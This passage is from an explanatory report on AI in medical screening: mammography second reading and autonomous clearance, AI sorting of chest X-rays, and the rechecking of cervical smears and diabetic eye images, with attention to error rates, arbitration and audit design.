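Altogether the programme found 24 extra cancers among about 25,000 women, but it also led to 46 recalls of women who turned out not to have cancer. This was an efficient use of reading time, because live use took 108 extra readings for each cancer added, compared with about 1,200 by the second radiologist in the study of blinded double reading described earlier. The true gap may be smaller, because cancers were unusually common among the Hungarian women. Ng and colleagues suggest this was because screening had only recently resumed after the pandemic.

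The yield fell from 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women in the pilot to 0.7 in live use. Kheiron's software used a stricter threshold in live use, to limit the extra reading, but that probably isn't the main reason for the drop. The yield also halved, from 1.2 to 0.6, at an even stricter simulated threshold that was the same in both phases. Chance may have contributed, and so may a change in procedure. In the pilot, three radiologists reviewed every flagged image before one of them made the decision, whereas in live use one radiologist reviewed it alone.

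Ng and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 98.4% for the whole process in live use, up from 94.1% without AI. Both figures are almost certainly too high. The researchers followed the women for only two to nine months, and the next screen was two years away, so they had little chance to learn of cancers that both the radiologists and the AI had missed. They also could not tell whether the reviewing radiologists were right to dismiss 1,138 of the 1,186 flags in live use.

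### What British arbitrators did with correct AI flags

Early British studies of AI as a second reader had no live arbitration. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) combined the first reader's historical opinion with the AI's. Where the two disagreed, the study used the historical arbitration decision or, if there had been no arbitration, the second reader's opinion. An AI flag was therefore always overruled if both human readers had originally cleared the image, so the AI could never get credit for finding a cancer that both had missed.

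*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) looked at what a reader and Google's AI had flagged before arbitration. Across five NHS services, the reader and AI together flagged 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that the two readers had flagged. Detection rose by 18–20%. Readings fell by 46% and arbitration readings rose by 60%, for a net saving of about a third of readers' time. Detection would rise this much in practice only if arbitrators accepted the AI's correct flags.

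Warren and colleagues tested this with real arbitrators and the same software at two of the services. Before arbitration, one reader plus AI flagged 65.4% of the 723 cancers that appeared within 39 months, compared with 55.7% for two readers, a difference of about 70 cancers. After arbitration, the difference shrank to about nine, and it was no longer clear that AI had helped to find more cancers.

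The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. The original screening programme had found 13 of these cancers at the time, 28 appeared later as interval cancers, and the next screening round found the other 52. Judging from its reported sensitivity, the AI had flagged roughly 105 of the interval and next-round cancers, which the original readers had missed. The arbitrators therefore rejected about three quarters of its correct flags on these cancers, compared with only about 4% on cancers that the programme had found at the time.

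Not all 93 flags would have led to an early diagnosis. For 84 of the women, the researchers could compare the AI's marks with the location of the cancer. In 36 of them, the AI had marked only the wrong places, so an assessment clinic might have investigated a harmless spot and sent the woman home. In the other 48, the AI had correctly marked at least one cancer. Those 48 women amount to about one per 1,000 screened, a substantial loss for a programme that found 7.8 per 1,000.

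The arbitrators also correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged, so they dismissed about 25 false alarms for every cancer. Accepting every AI flag they rejected would have raised the recall rate from 3.9% to about 9%. Few services would want that increase, because only about 4% of the additional women recalled would have had cancer. The arbitrators were right to be sceptical of the AI in general, but they couldn't tell which 93 of the roughly 2,400 flags they rejected were cancers.

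The AI gave them little help. It drew boxes around suspicious areas but didn't score how suspicious each one was. In the 93 cases, it also drew an average of 1.27 boxes in the wrong place, compared with 0.52 across all women with cancer. It couldn't use earlier mammograms, which were available for three quarters of these women. An arbitrator who saw that an area hadn't changed since the last screen might reasonably have discounted it.

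Only one of the 22 arbitrators had used AI before, and their training consisted of a ten-minute video, 100 example cases and a short pilot. They might learn with practice which flags to take seriously, especially if the service told them when a woman whose flag they had dismissed later developed cancer. But this feedback would take up to three years, and each arbitrator would see few such cases.

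Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence score for each marked area, letting the AI use earlier images, and reducing the number of false marks. A more radical option is to recall women without arbitration when the AI is very confident. Arbitrators then couldn't dismiss the correct flags in this group, but they also couldn't screen out the false alarms, so the option's value depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts cancer. A service could also hide from arbitrators whether a person or the AI raised the flag, which would at least show whether they were reacting to the image or to who had flagged it. Warren and colleagues couldn't do this because the AI's marks were on the images and the human readers' opinions were on paper.

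A Scottish evaluation suggests that AI could deliver more than Warren and colleagues found. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) studied several ways of adding AI to the usual reading. They estimate that their main design could find 10.4% more cancers, about one more per 1,000 women, with slightly fewer recalls and up to 31% less work. They compared 17 scenarios, according to the University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. The best scenario used the AI twice, first to replace the second reader and then, as in Hungary, to check for cancers missed in cases given the all-clear. Three of the researchers, including Ng, had also worked on the Hungarian study. These gains are estimates, and the London results show how much of such a gain arbitrators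 can remove.

The number of disagreements also depends heavily on the AI's threshold. Before the recalibration mentioned earlier, Google's AI flagged 11.3% of women at one London service and 12.3% at another, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. Afterwards, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. If the system had been live, the original threshold would have overwhelmed the arbitrators with cases. A sudden rise in disagreements may reflect the AI's settings more than anyone's accuracy.

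### Checking finished reports

Hospitals can use the same idea outside screening. After a radiologist has reported a scan, an AI examines the image and a second program reads the report. If the AI detects a disease that the report doesn't mention, a radiologist looks at the scan again. An invented example shows how many errors such an audit might find and how many false alarms it would raise.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 chest scans, and 1,000 of them show a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists reported 950 of the clots and missed 50. The AI flags 30 of the 50 missed clots, and it also flags 5% of the 9,000 scans without a clot. The hospital then has 480 mismatches to review, of which 450 are false alarms and 30 are missed clots, or one in every 16 scans reviewed. If the hospital instead reviewed 480 scans picked at random from those reported as clear, it would expect to find fewer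 than three missed clots.

The share of reviews that reveal a missed clot depends heavily on the AI's specificity. If the AI wrongly flagged 1% of the scans without a clot instead of 5%, there would be 90 false alarms, and one review in four would reveal a missed clot. Errors by the program that reads the reports also add work. If it overlooked the clot in 2% of the 950 correct reports, the hospital would have to review up to 19 more scans on which the radiologist and the AI had agreed.

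The audit would also miss any report of a clot that wasn't there, unless the hospital also reviewed cases where the radiologist reported a clot and the AI didn't. Many of those would be clots that the AI had missed, so reviewing them would tell the hospital more about the AI than about the radiologists.

A review helps the patient less when it comes late, as with a random audit. The Hungarian pilot had this problem because it recalled women who had already received an all-clear. In live use, the provider waited for the additional review before sending results.

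Reviewing radiologists can also dismiss correct flags, as the London arbitrators did. If they accepted 70% of the 30 correct flags, the audit would find 21 of the 50 missed clots. It would miss nine because the reviewers rejected the AI's flag, and 20 because the AI had missed them too. A hospital that counted only the errors it found would conclude that its radiologists missed 2.2% of clots (21 of 971), when the true rate was 5%.

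## Deployed systems that sort images into normal and suspicious

Observational studies of AI in routine use include far more cases than most trials, and the cases are read by ordinary staff using whatever machines and software the service has. The MASAI trial had 16 radiologists, one software version and one make of mammography machine, while the German study PRAIM had 119 radiologists at 12 sites, machines from five makers, and ten software updates while it ran.

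The drawback of studying deployed systems is that nobody assigns patients at random. Radiologists may use AI for some images and not others, or a service may change something else in the year it introduces the software. In both cases, the patients seen with and without AI may differ for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Before and after in Denmark

The simplest design compares a service before and after it adopts AI. Lauritzen and colleagues did this in a 2024 study of Danish breast screening. After the change, one radiologist instead of two read the mammograms that AI rated as low risk. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and the reading workload fell by 33.5%. Per 100,000 women screened, that would be 120 more cancers found and 760 fewer false positives.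 If the workload fell only because second reads were dropped, about two thirds of the mammograms had only one reader.

Other changes between the two periods, such as in the radiologists' experience or the share of women attending for the first time, could also have contributed. The fall in false positives is a reason for caution because MASAI found no difference in specificity, although the Danish service started with more false positives than MASAI's control group and so had more room to improve. The review doesn't report interval cancers for Denmark, so its figures can't show whether single reading missed more cancers, and MASAI is much better evidence on that question.

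### Germany's safety net

PRAIM avoids the before-and-after problem by comparing images read with and without AI during the same 20 months, from July 2021 to February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reports the results, which cover 461,818 women. In Germany, two radiologists independently read every mammogram, and a consensus conference discusses any image that either of them flags. PRAIM kept both readers and counted an examination as AI-supported if at least one of them used software from the Berlin company Vara.

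The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist. It was calibrated to tag about 60% of all examinations this way, and in practice tagged 56.7%. Radiologists still read the tagged images, but faster, taking a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 seconds for images with no label.

The software scored about 1.5% of examinations as suspicious enough to trigger what Vara calls the safety net. The radiologist first read the image without any marks. If the radiologist cleared it, the software showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look. The radiologist could then change the decision or keep it. For suspicious images, this order lets radiologists form their own opinion before the AI can influence them, but the tag on normal images is visible from the start.

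| What happened in the AI group (260,739 women) | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI score high enough to trigger the safety net | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had cleared the image and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled after an accepted alert | 541 |
| Cancer found after an accepted alert | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, and one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. In Hungary, the live service described earlier reviewed 108 flagged images for each extra cancer. But the Hungarian AI rechecked only images that both radiologists had cleared, whereas the German alert appeared as soon as one of them had. The other German radiologist may have flagged some of the 204 cancers anyway, so the researchers' claim that all of these would otherwise have been missed is probably too strong.

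Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. The PRAIM researchers plan to look for later cancers among the women whose alerts were rejected, after two to three years of follow-up. In London, arbitrators rejected about 2,400 AI flags, including those for 93 women with cancer.

### Did the normal tag make readers careless?

A reader who sees the word "normal" before opening an image might look less carefully. The software also scored the images in the control group, so researchers can compare what happened to normal-tagged images in both groups.

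| Images the AI tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Woman recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 images | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Readers using the AI sent just as many of these images to a consensus conference, which suggests that they did not simply defer to the tag. But they found only 20 cancers, when they would have found about 36 at the control group's rate.

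Chance alone could just barely explain a difference of this size. The radiologists' choice of cases could also explain it, because a radiologist who noticed something odd in a tagged image might have switched to the ordinary software to report it. The comparison is a reason to study the tag's effect more closely, ideally by hiding the tag from readers for a random share of images.

### Adjusting for the radiologists' choices

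That kind of switching was common. Some radiologists read the normal-tagged images in Vara's software and the rest in their usual program, partly because Vara's software could not at first enlarge all four views together. The researchers had not expected this, and they had to change their analysis because it left the control group with a disproportionate share of suspicious images.

The researchers estimated the probability that each examination's readers would use the AI, given who the readers were and whether the image had a normal tag. They then gave the most weight to examinations that were about as likely to be read with AI as without it. Suppose a pair of radiologists read 900 of 1,000 tagged images with AI and 100 without it. Each of the 900 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the 100 a weight of 0.9, so both sets count as 90 images.

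| Per 1,000 women | With AI, raw | Without AI, raw | With AI, adjusted | Without AI, adjusted | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (+5.7% to +30.8%) |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to +1.7%) |

The adjustment more than doubles the gain in detection, from about 8% to 17.6%, and turns a 16% increase in recalls into a slight decrease. The AI group had more images tagged normal, which should have lowered its recall rate, so the radiologists who used the AI most were probably already recalling more women than their colleagues.

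To check their method, the researchers adjusted for individual radiologists instead of pairs or larger teams, and found a similar gain of 19.0%. They also ran a placebo comparison in which AI could not have had an effect, and found a difference of only 0.8%. They conclude that no bias remained, but the interval around that difference runs from −9.9% to +11.6%, so a bias of several percentage points is still possible.

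One possible source is that the adjustment treats all images without a normal tag alike. In the raw data, 3.7% of these images in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group scored high enough to trigger the safety net. So the AI group may have had slightly more cancers to find, although this difference could shrink once the same radiologists' images are compared.

AI probably increased detection, as it did in MASAI, but the 17.6% increase is less certain than the same result from a randomised trial would be. It is also an average over three updates of the underlying AI models. Stefan Bunk, Vara's chief technology officer, co-wrote the paper.

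As in MASAI, some of the extra detections may be overdiagnosis. Of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women, 0.6 was in situ disease. The increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant, and radiologists with AI found fewer of the most aggressive-looking grade (0.6 per 1,000, compared with 0.8 without AI). The published results do not include interval cancers, which would help show whether the extra detections prevented later harm.

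### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

PRAIM also estimated what would have happened if the AI alone had cleared the women whose images it tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, the recall rate would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer readings to do.

The AI group's raw figures imply that, in a service with 100,000 women, radiologists would miss about eight cancers that they now find among the normal-tagged images, and about 730 women would avoid a recall. Many services might accept that trade-off, since only one in 95 of these recalls led to a cancer diagnosis. But the eight include only cancers that radiologists found, and follow-up could reveal others that both the radiologists and the AI had missed.

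In September 2026, Vara obtained European certification for AI that clears mammograms without a radiologist. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM, the main study cited in support, tested AI with two radiologists, not autonomous clearance. The certified arrangement also requires only one radiologist to read the remaining images, whereas the recalculation assumed that readers would keep working as they had in the study. A year earlier, the company had announced approval for its software as an independent second reader, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara granted CE mark for AI breast imaging software*.

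Radiologists might read the remaining images better than before because of the prevalence effect. In PRAIM, cancer was more than twice as common among the images without a normal tag as among all images. But radiologists might tire sooner when few of the cases are easy. The recalculation can't account for either effect.

Certification does not require any programme to adopt the arrangement. Its use will depend on national guidelines, so there may be no results from routine use for some time.

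### Chest X-rays with no reader

Chest X-rays have come closer to large-scale autonomous reporting because many healthy people have them for check-ups or visas. In the largest prospective test, held in Moscow between May and September 2024, three AI products sorted 575,549 preventive chest examinations and cleared 54.8% as normal. Vasilev, in *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations*, reports clinically significant errors in 0.05% of cases.

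That percentage is a share of all examinations, including those the AI sent to a radiologist. All 290 errors were among the roughly 315,500 images the AI cleared, so the error rate for people told that all was well was about 0.09%, or one in 1,090.

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) compares this test with ten other studies. The next table shows five of the 11 studies, with error rates calculated from the review's counts. Vasilev and colleagues had to reconstruct most of these counts from published accuracy figures, so they are approximate.

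| Setting | Images | Share cleared | Abnormal images cleared | Abnormal per 1,000 cleared | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow, preventive examinations | 575,549 | 54.8% | 290 | 0.9 | 99.9% |
| United Arab Emirates, visa screening | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 749 | 0.8 | 96.2% |
| India, several sites | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 | 1.0 | 66.7% |
| South Korea, health screening | 5,887 | 42.9% | 18 | 7.1 | 97.2% |
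| Singapore, general hospital | 20,944 | 28.6% | 299 | 50 | 97.6% |

The Indian system missed a third of the abnormal images, yet the share of its cleared images that were abnormal was about as low as in Moscow and the Emirates. Only 0.3% of the Indian images were abnormal, so even a system that cleared everything would have been wrong about three times in 1,000. The AI in the Singapore hospital had a high sensitivity, but one in 20 of the images it cleared was abnormal, because more than half of all the images were. An error rate measured among healthy people at a check-up therefore can't be applied to hospital patients.

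The 99.9% sensitivity reported for Moscow is almost certainly too high, because the reviewers assumed that all 260,058 images the AI did not clear were truly abnormal. They state that between 1% and 20% of chest X-rays show disease. If 1% of the people X-rayed in Moscow had a clinically significant finding, the AI missed about 5% of them, and if 20% did, it missed about 0.3%. The three products had been set to a sensitivity of 100% but evidently did not achieve it in use.

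### What the Moscow systems missed

In *Анализ ошибок автоматической сортировки профилактических исследований грудной клетки*, Бажин, Васильев and Владзимирский (2025) had two experienced radiologists re-examine the 290 significant errors, this time with the patients' records. In 188 cases the AI had overlooked a cloudy area in the lung, which can be a sign of pneumonia or tuberculosis. Another 78 images showed a small dense spot, which was larger than 10 millimetres in 12 of them.

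Adding a second AI product reduced the number of errors by 31.6%. If the two products had made errors independently, a sensitive second product should have caught nearly all of the first one's errors, so they evidently made errors on many of the same images. Adding the second product also reduced the number of images cleared, because either product could send an image to a radiologist.

Keeping people with symptoms of a respiratory infection out of the automated stream may be a more effective remedy. According to the records, 161 of the 188 people with cloudy areas had such symptoms and abnormal breathing sounds. They should have been sent for a diagnostic X-ray, read by a radiologist, instead of a preventive one. Excluding them would have prevented 56% of the significant errors. A service could identify such people by asking about fever and cough before the X-ray, although some would not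 mention their symptoms and some people with only a cold would add to the radiologists' work.

The Moscow researchers work for the city's own diagnostics centre, which helped to run the experiment, and they favour wider use. Their error count also depends on what the expert readers noticed, so someone whose early tumour was missed by both the AI and the experts would count as correctly cleared.

### Who checks the cleared images?

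The Lithuanian company Oxipit has European certification for its AI to report normal chest X-rays without a human reader. But this remains illegal in the United Kingdom, where a human operator must sign every report, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. The Moscow researchers want the regulations updated before the AI works alone.

Random rechecking has so far been documented more often as a proposal than in actual use. The British paper recommends it but gives no example of a hospital that does it. It also suggests that trainee radiologists give a second report on X-rays the AI called normal, so that they keep seeing healthy lungs. These reports could also serve as an audit, but trainees would miss some errors that a specialist would catch, so the hospital would have to allow for that when estimating the error rate.

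At Moscow's error rate, an audit of a random 1% of the cleared images, or about 3,150, would be expected to include about three significant errors. The earlier calculation gave an 84% chance of detecting a doubling of the error rate when ten errors were expected. To expect ten, radiologists would have to reread about 10,900 images, only 3.5% of the 315,500 readings saved in five months. A single hospital that clears 10,000 X-rays a year would expect only nine errors even if it rechecked them all, so hospitals using the same software would do better to pool their audits.

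Waiting for complaints is a poor way to find missed diagnoses. The British researchers note that hospitals rarely report problems with medical devices, and a patient whose X-ray came back normal may never learn that it showed signs of a disease diagnosed later.

### Watching for drift

An AI system's performance can change after a software update, a new scanner or a change in the patients who attend, which is known as drift. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* explains that most studies have tested one program at a single site with one make of machine, so the accuracy they report may not hold if a service buys a different make.

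The share of images that the AI clears or flags gives the quickest warning of a problem, because a service can measure it every day without knowing who has cancer. A typical PRAIM site screened about 24,000 women a year, or 2,000 a month. If the AI normally tags 57% of images as normal, random variation should move the monthly figure by no more than about two percentage points. A drop to 52% after a new scanner arrived would be noticeable within a month.

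Researchers had to recalibrate Google's mammography AI at 12 NHS sites because of a shift of this kind. The silent run there covered 9,266 cases, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. That is plenty for noticing such a shift, but at the NHS services' usual detection rate, these cases would include only about 70 cancers, too few to measure a modest change in sensitivity.

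The cancer detection rate is more directly relevant but takes much longer to reveal a change. At 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, the typical PRAIM site would find about 161 a year. If an update caused the site to miss 10% of these, the count would fall to about 145. Even with a full year of data, an alarm set to go off by chance in no more than 5% of years would detect that fall only about a third of the time.

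An update could also change which images the AI clears without changing how many. To detect this, a service can run the new version on stored mammograms from women known to have had cancer before using it on patients. In PRAIM, the software tagged 1.6% of the cancers found as normal. At that rate, it would tag about eight of 500 stored cancers as normal. If a new version doubled the rate, a test with the same 5% limit on false alarms would detect the change 73% of the time. The typical site would need three years to find 500 new cancers. But stored images can't show how the AI will perform with a new scanner, so after that kind of change radiologists would need to read everything for a while.

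Vara sells its autonomous mode with a monitoring system called ATMON, which tracks scanner changes, system faults and daily performance signals at each site. If these move outside set limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading every image. The Next Web reports that ATMON also tracks detection and recall rates. These descriptions come from the company, and its announcement gives no figures on how often ATMON has raised an alarm or how large a loss of accuracy it can detect. The announcement also doesn't mention radiologists rereading a random sample of cleared images, which would measure missed cancers more directly than the signals it lists.

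Going back to full reading also requires enough radiologists. If a service had let the AI clear 57% of its images, its radiologists would have 2.3 times as many to read, even with the same number of readers per image. If the service had cut its staff in the meantime, women would have to wait longer for their results for every image to be read.

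## Decades of routine rechecking: cervical smears and diabetic eye images

Random rechecks of the X-rays that AI clears are still mostly a proposal, but American laboratories have rechecked normal cervical smears for decades, and England's diabetic eye screening programme has done the same with normal photographs of the retina. People make the first decision in both kinds of screening, so their records mainly show how well rechecking works on human errors. Scotland's eye programme has let software clear many patients since about 2011, which allows some comparison between human and software decisions.

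### The 10% rule for smears

A cervical smear, or Pap smear, is a sample of cells from the cervix spread on a glass slide. A technologist, called a screener, searches it under a microscope for a few abnormal cells among thousands of normal ones. A pathologist examines the slides the screener finds suspicious, but only the screener sees most of the others.

In 1987, American press reports described laboratories that paid screeners by the slide and missed cancers because the screeners worked too fast. Congress passed a law on laboratory quality the next year, and later regulations set a minimum amount of rechecking and a maximum workload.

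The regulation requires "a review of slides from at least 10 percent of the gynecologic cases" that screeners have judged negative. The laboratory picks cases at random but, where possible, includes some from women with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. Targeting higher-risk cases helps to find errors but makes the overall error rate harder to estimate. Screeners should not know which slides a colleague will recheck. The laboratory must finish the recheck before it reports the results, so a woman in the sample benefits directly, unlike a patient whose AI result goes out before an audit. A laboratory with only one qualified person is exempt.

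A screener may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, and the regulation warns laboratories not to treat this maximum as a target. A screener who examines 100 slides in an eight-hour day has an average of 4.8 minutes for each. *Standard; Cytotechnologist responsibilities* (2010), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires screeners to record their hours and the slides they examine for every employer, which makes it harder to exceed the limit by taking a second job.

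New York State's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2016), goes further by requiring a recheck of at least 10% of each screener's negatives and counting those slides towards the rechecker's daily limit. Proposed standards from the Wadsworth Center (2026) set that limit at 80 smears a day, or six minutes each.

The federal rules also require laboratories to look for errors outside the 10% sample. When a woman turns out to have high-grade disease, the laboratory must re-examine any negative smears it still holds from her previous five years. This can reveal old mistakes, but too late to prevent the disease from progressing.

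### A minute for every slide

British laboratories chose a different check, rapid rescreening, in which a second screener looks briefly at every slide the first one passed. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, reports that specialists proposed the method for routine quality control in 1995 and recommended 60 seconds a slide. By 1999, all Welsh laboratories and 96% of English ones were using it, although the time they spent on each slide varied.

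A meta-analysis of 14 studies measured how many abnormalities the quick look finds. It also pooled historical data on full rescreening of random samples to estimate how many a 10% recheck would find in the same workload. The table converts the results to numbers per 10,000 slides judged negative. The last column is the 10% figures multiplied by ten.

| Missed abnormalities found per 10,000 negative slides | Quick look at every slide | Full recheck of a random 10% | Full recheck of every slide |
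|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality | 18 | 3.8 | 38 |
| Precancerous changes of any grade | 7 | 1.3 | 13 |
| High-grade precancerous changes | 2 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

The quick look finds nearly five times as many abnormalities as the 10% recheck and about eight times as many high-grade ones. The 10% recheck is more sensitive on each slide it covers, but it leaves 90% of the slides unexamined. The quick look finds just under half of the abnormalities that a full recheck of every slide would find, but about four fifths of the high-grade ones, perhaps because these are easier to spot. The high-grade figures are imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for the quick look runs from one to three per 10,000.

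The quick look takes more time overall. At a minute each, 10,000 slides take 167 hours, and judging by the pooled results, screeners would flag 200 to 300 of them for a proper examination, which brings the total to roughly 190 hours. A full recheck of 1,000 slides takes at least 80 hours at the federal limit. Even so, the quick look is clearly the better use of staff for correcting errors, because it finds about twice as many abnormalities per hour and more than three times as many high-grade ones.

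The 10% recheck is more useful for judging individual screeners. Federal rules require laboratories to compare each screener's results with those of the whole laboratory. If a screener passes 20,000 slides a year, colleagues fully recheck 2,000 of them and, at the rates in the table, find about eight missed abnormalities. An alarm set at 14 missed abnormalities a year would detect a doubled miss rate about 73% of the time, with a false alarm in 3% of years. But the sample would contain a missed high-grade change only once every two years on average, so it is almost useless for tracking the most dangerous errors.

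A rapid check also needs checking. The second screener knows that a colleague has passed every slide, and fewer than one in 200 of those slides contains an abnormality that even a full recheck would find. People miss more under these conditions because of the prevalence effect. According to the Welsh review, at least two laboratories tested for this by mixing slides known to be abnormal into the stack. They did this in live work, long before anyone did the same with AI.

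Another remedy is rapid prescreening, in which a screener looks at each slide for about a minute before anyone has examined it fully. The screener therefore has no earlier result to rely on. A meta-analysis found that prescreeners detected 65% of all abnormal slides and 86% of those with high-grade changes. They detected more when they spent longer on each slide and fewer when their workload was higher, which supports limiting the number of slides per screener.

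A laboratory can also use prescreening to measure its main screeners, by counting how many of the abnormal slides caught in the quick look were also caught in the full examination. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* describes how a Montreal laboratory did this with 51,792 routine smears over 16 months to estimate the sensitivity of each screener and of the laboratory as a whole. The estimates are probably too high, because abnormalities that can be spotted within a minute are easier to find than average. Capture–recapture estimates have the same bias.

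### When machines began to read smears

In 1998, the US regulator approved a machine called AutoPap, later sold as FocalPoint, for the first screening of cervical smears. It ranks slides by how likely they are to be abnormal. The laboratory can file up to 25% of slides as normal without anyone looking at them, and screeners examine the rest. The machine also selects at least 15% of slides for a second human examination.

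Because the machine selects the slides it ranks as most suspicious, the second examination should find more errors per slide than rechecking a random 10%. But a laboratory would still need to examine a random sample of the 25% that nobody sees to estimate how many of those are abnormal.

Later systems kept a person involved in every case. The ThinPrep Imaging System, approved in 2003, directs the screener to 22 areas of a slide, and the screener examines the whole slide if any of them looks abnormal. US guidance counts a slide as half a slide if the screener views only these areas, so a person can review up to 200 a day. The Genius system, authorised in 2024, photographs the slide and uses AI to select a gallery of the most worrying cells for a person to judge. If the gallery omits the abnormal cells, even a careful reviewer may pass the slide, and a second reviewer who looks only at the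 same gallery probably will too. A useful recheck therefore has to cover the whole slide.

British laboratories now test samples first for human papillomavirus, which causes nearly all cervical cancers, and examine the cells only if they find the virus. They therefore no longer need to read most of the slides that would once have had rapid rescreening.

### Three ways to grade eye photographs

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It often causes no symptoms until it threatens sight, so screening programmes regularly photograph the eyes of people with diabetes. Mild damage usually needs only another test later. More serious damage, called referable disease, needs closer monitoring or treatment. It includes maculopathy, which affects the centre of the retina; pre-proliferative retinopathy, in which the damage is widespread; and proliferative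 retinopathy, in which fragile new vessels grow.

| | Images a person grades | Routine quality check | Published performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | All | Second grading of a random 10% of images graded normal | First graders miss 2–4% of referable cases |
| Scotland | About 60% of patients' images, after software clears the rest | National quality assurance scheme | Less sensitive than human graders to any retinopathy |
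| US autonomous devices | None before the result | No national recheck | 13% of cases beyond the mild stage missed in the first device's main trial |

The error rates in the table are not directly comparable, because the studies counted different stages of disease and used different standards of truth.

### England's random 10%

In England's diabetic eye screening programme, a grader examines every set of photographs. A second grader then examines the sets with signs of retinopathy and a random 10% of those the first called normal. The second grader does not see the first one's decision, according to *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025). If the two disagree, a senior grader arbitrates. The programme expects graders to detect more than 85% of referable disease.

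Published results are better than that. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which human graders missed 2–4% of referable cases and 11% of mild ones. In two London programmes, the graders who read the images first marked 96.4% of 5,773 cases of active proliferative disease as referable. That share fell from 99.4% for patients under 30 to 91.7% for those aged 75 or over.

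These figures include only the misses that someone noticed. Only a random 10% of the images that a first grader calls normal are regraded, so a serious case among the other 90% is counted as healthy. In North East London, first graders marked 95.4% of known pre-proliferative cases as referable and recorded no retinopathy at all in 0.6%. If those 0.6% were all found through the random 10%, each represents about ten such misses, and the graders' true sensitivity would be nearer 90%. Some may have been found in other ways, so the true figure is probably between 90% and 95.4%.

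A local recheck also can't show whether a whole centre is too lenient. The government guidance *Diabetic eye screening* reports that in 2016–17 the share of patients graded as having no retinopathy ranged from 58% to 82% between local providers. The reasons are unknown, but patients or grading standards may have differed between providers. If first and second graders at one centre share habits, they will tend to agree and the recheck will look reassuring.

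Scotland addresses this with checks between centres. Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Diabetic eye screening* (2026) requires every regional health board to take part in a national external quality assurance scheme. Scottish rules have also required a senior local grader to review 500 images a year from each grader. A fixed number works better here than a percentage because 10% of a part-time grader's images might contain too few errors to be informative.

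### Scotland's automated first look

Scotland's software, iGradingM, checks the photographs before any person does. It clears patients whose images are good enough to grade and show no retinopathy, and up to three levels of human graders assess the rest. WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom* reports the software clears about 40% of patients, who then receive an invitation to their next routine screen.

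Fleming, Goatman and colleagues (2013), in *Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy*, describe an audit that Scotland requested to decide whether the software was safe to introduce. They ran it on 78,601 images from 33,535 consecutive patients. People had already graded the images, with clinical experts as arbitrators. This is a sound way to test software before it affects anyone's care, because people have also graded every image the software would have cleared.

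Once the software is in use, people no longer assign most of those grades. When Mellor and his colleagues compared iGradingM with a newer deep-learning program, they had routine data on 179,944 patients from 2006 to 2016, but only 744 images with quality assurance grades. Several hundred images can show how consistently people and software grade, but are too few to show how often the software misses a rare, serious case.

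The UK National Screening Committee's evidence review *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026) found that iGradingM alone was less sensitive than human graders to any retinopathy. So was the programme's final grade, as one would expect if human graders never see the images the software clears. "Any retinopathy" includes mild damage that needs no treatment, so this result is less worrying than low sensitivity to treatable disease would be. Still, it means that long use is not in itself evidence of a low error rate.

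### What a 10% recheck would find with newer software

England has not adopted automated grading. A proposal before the UK National Screening Committee would replace the first grader with software, and a second grader would still check a random 10% of the negatives. Rudnicka and colleagues tested eight commercial programs on images from 201,438 screening visits in North East London, all of which people had already graded. The table shows five of the programs.

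| Program | Visits flagged for human grading | Referable cases flagged | Pre-proliferative cases flagged | Proliferative cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 73.5% | 98.7% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| EyeCheckup AI | 64.9% | 95.8% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| EyeArt | 48.5% | 98.2% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| OphtAI | 34.1% | 89.8% | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| MONA | 22.8% | 84.2% | 98.4% | 96.8% |

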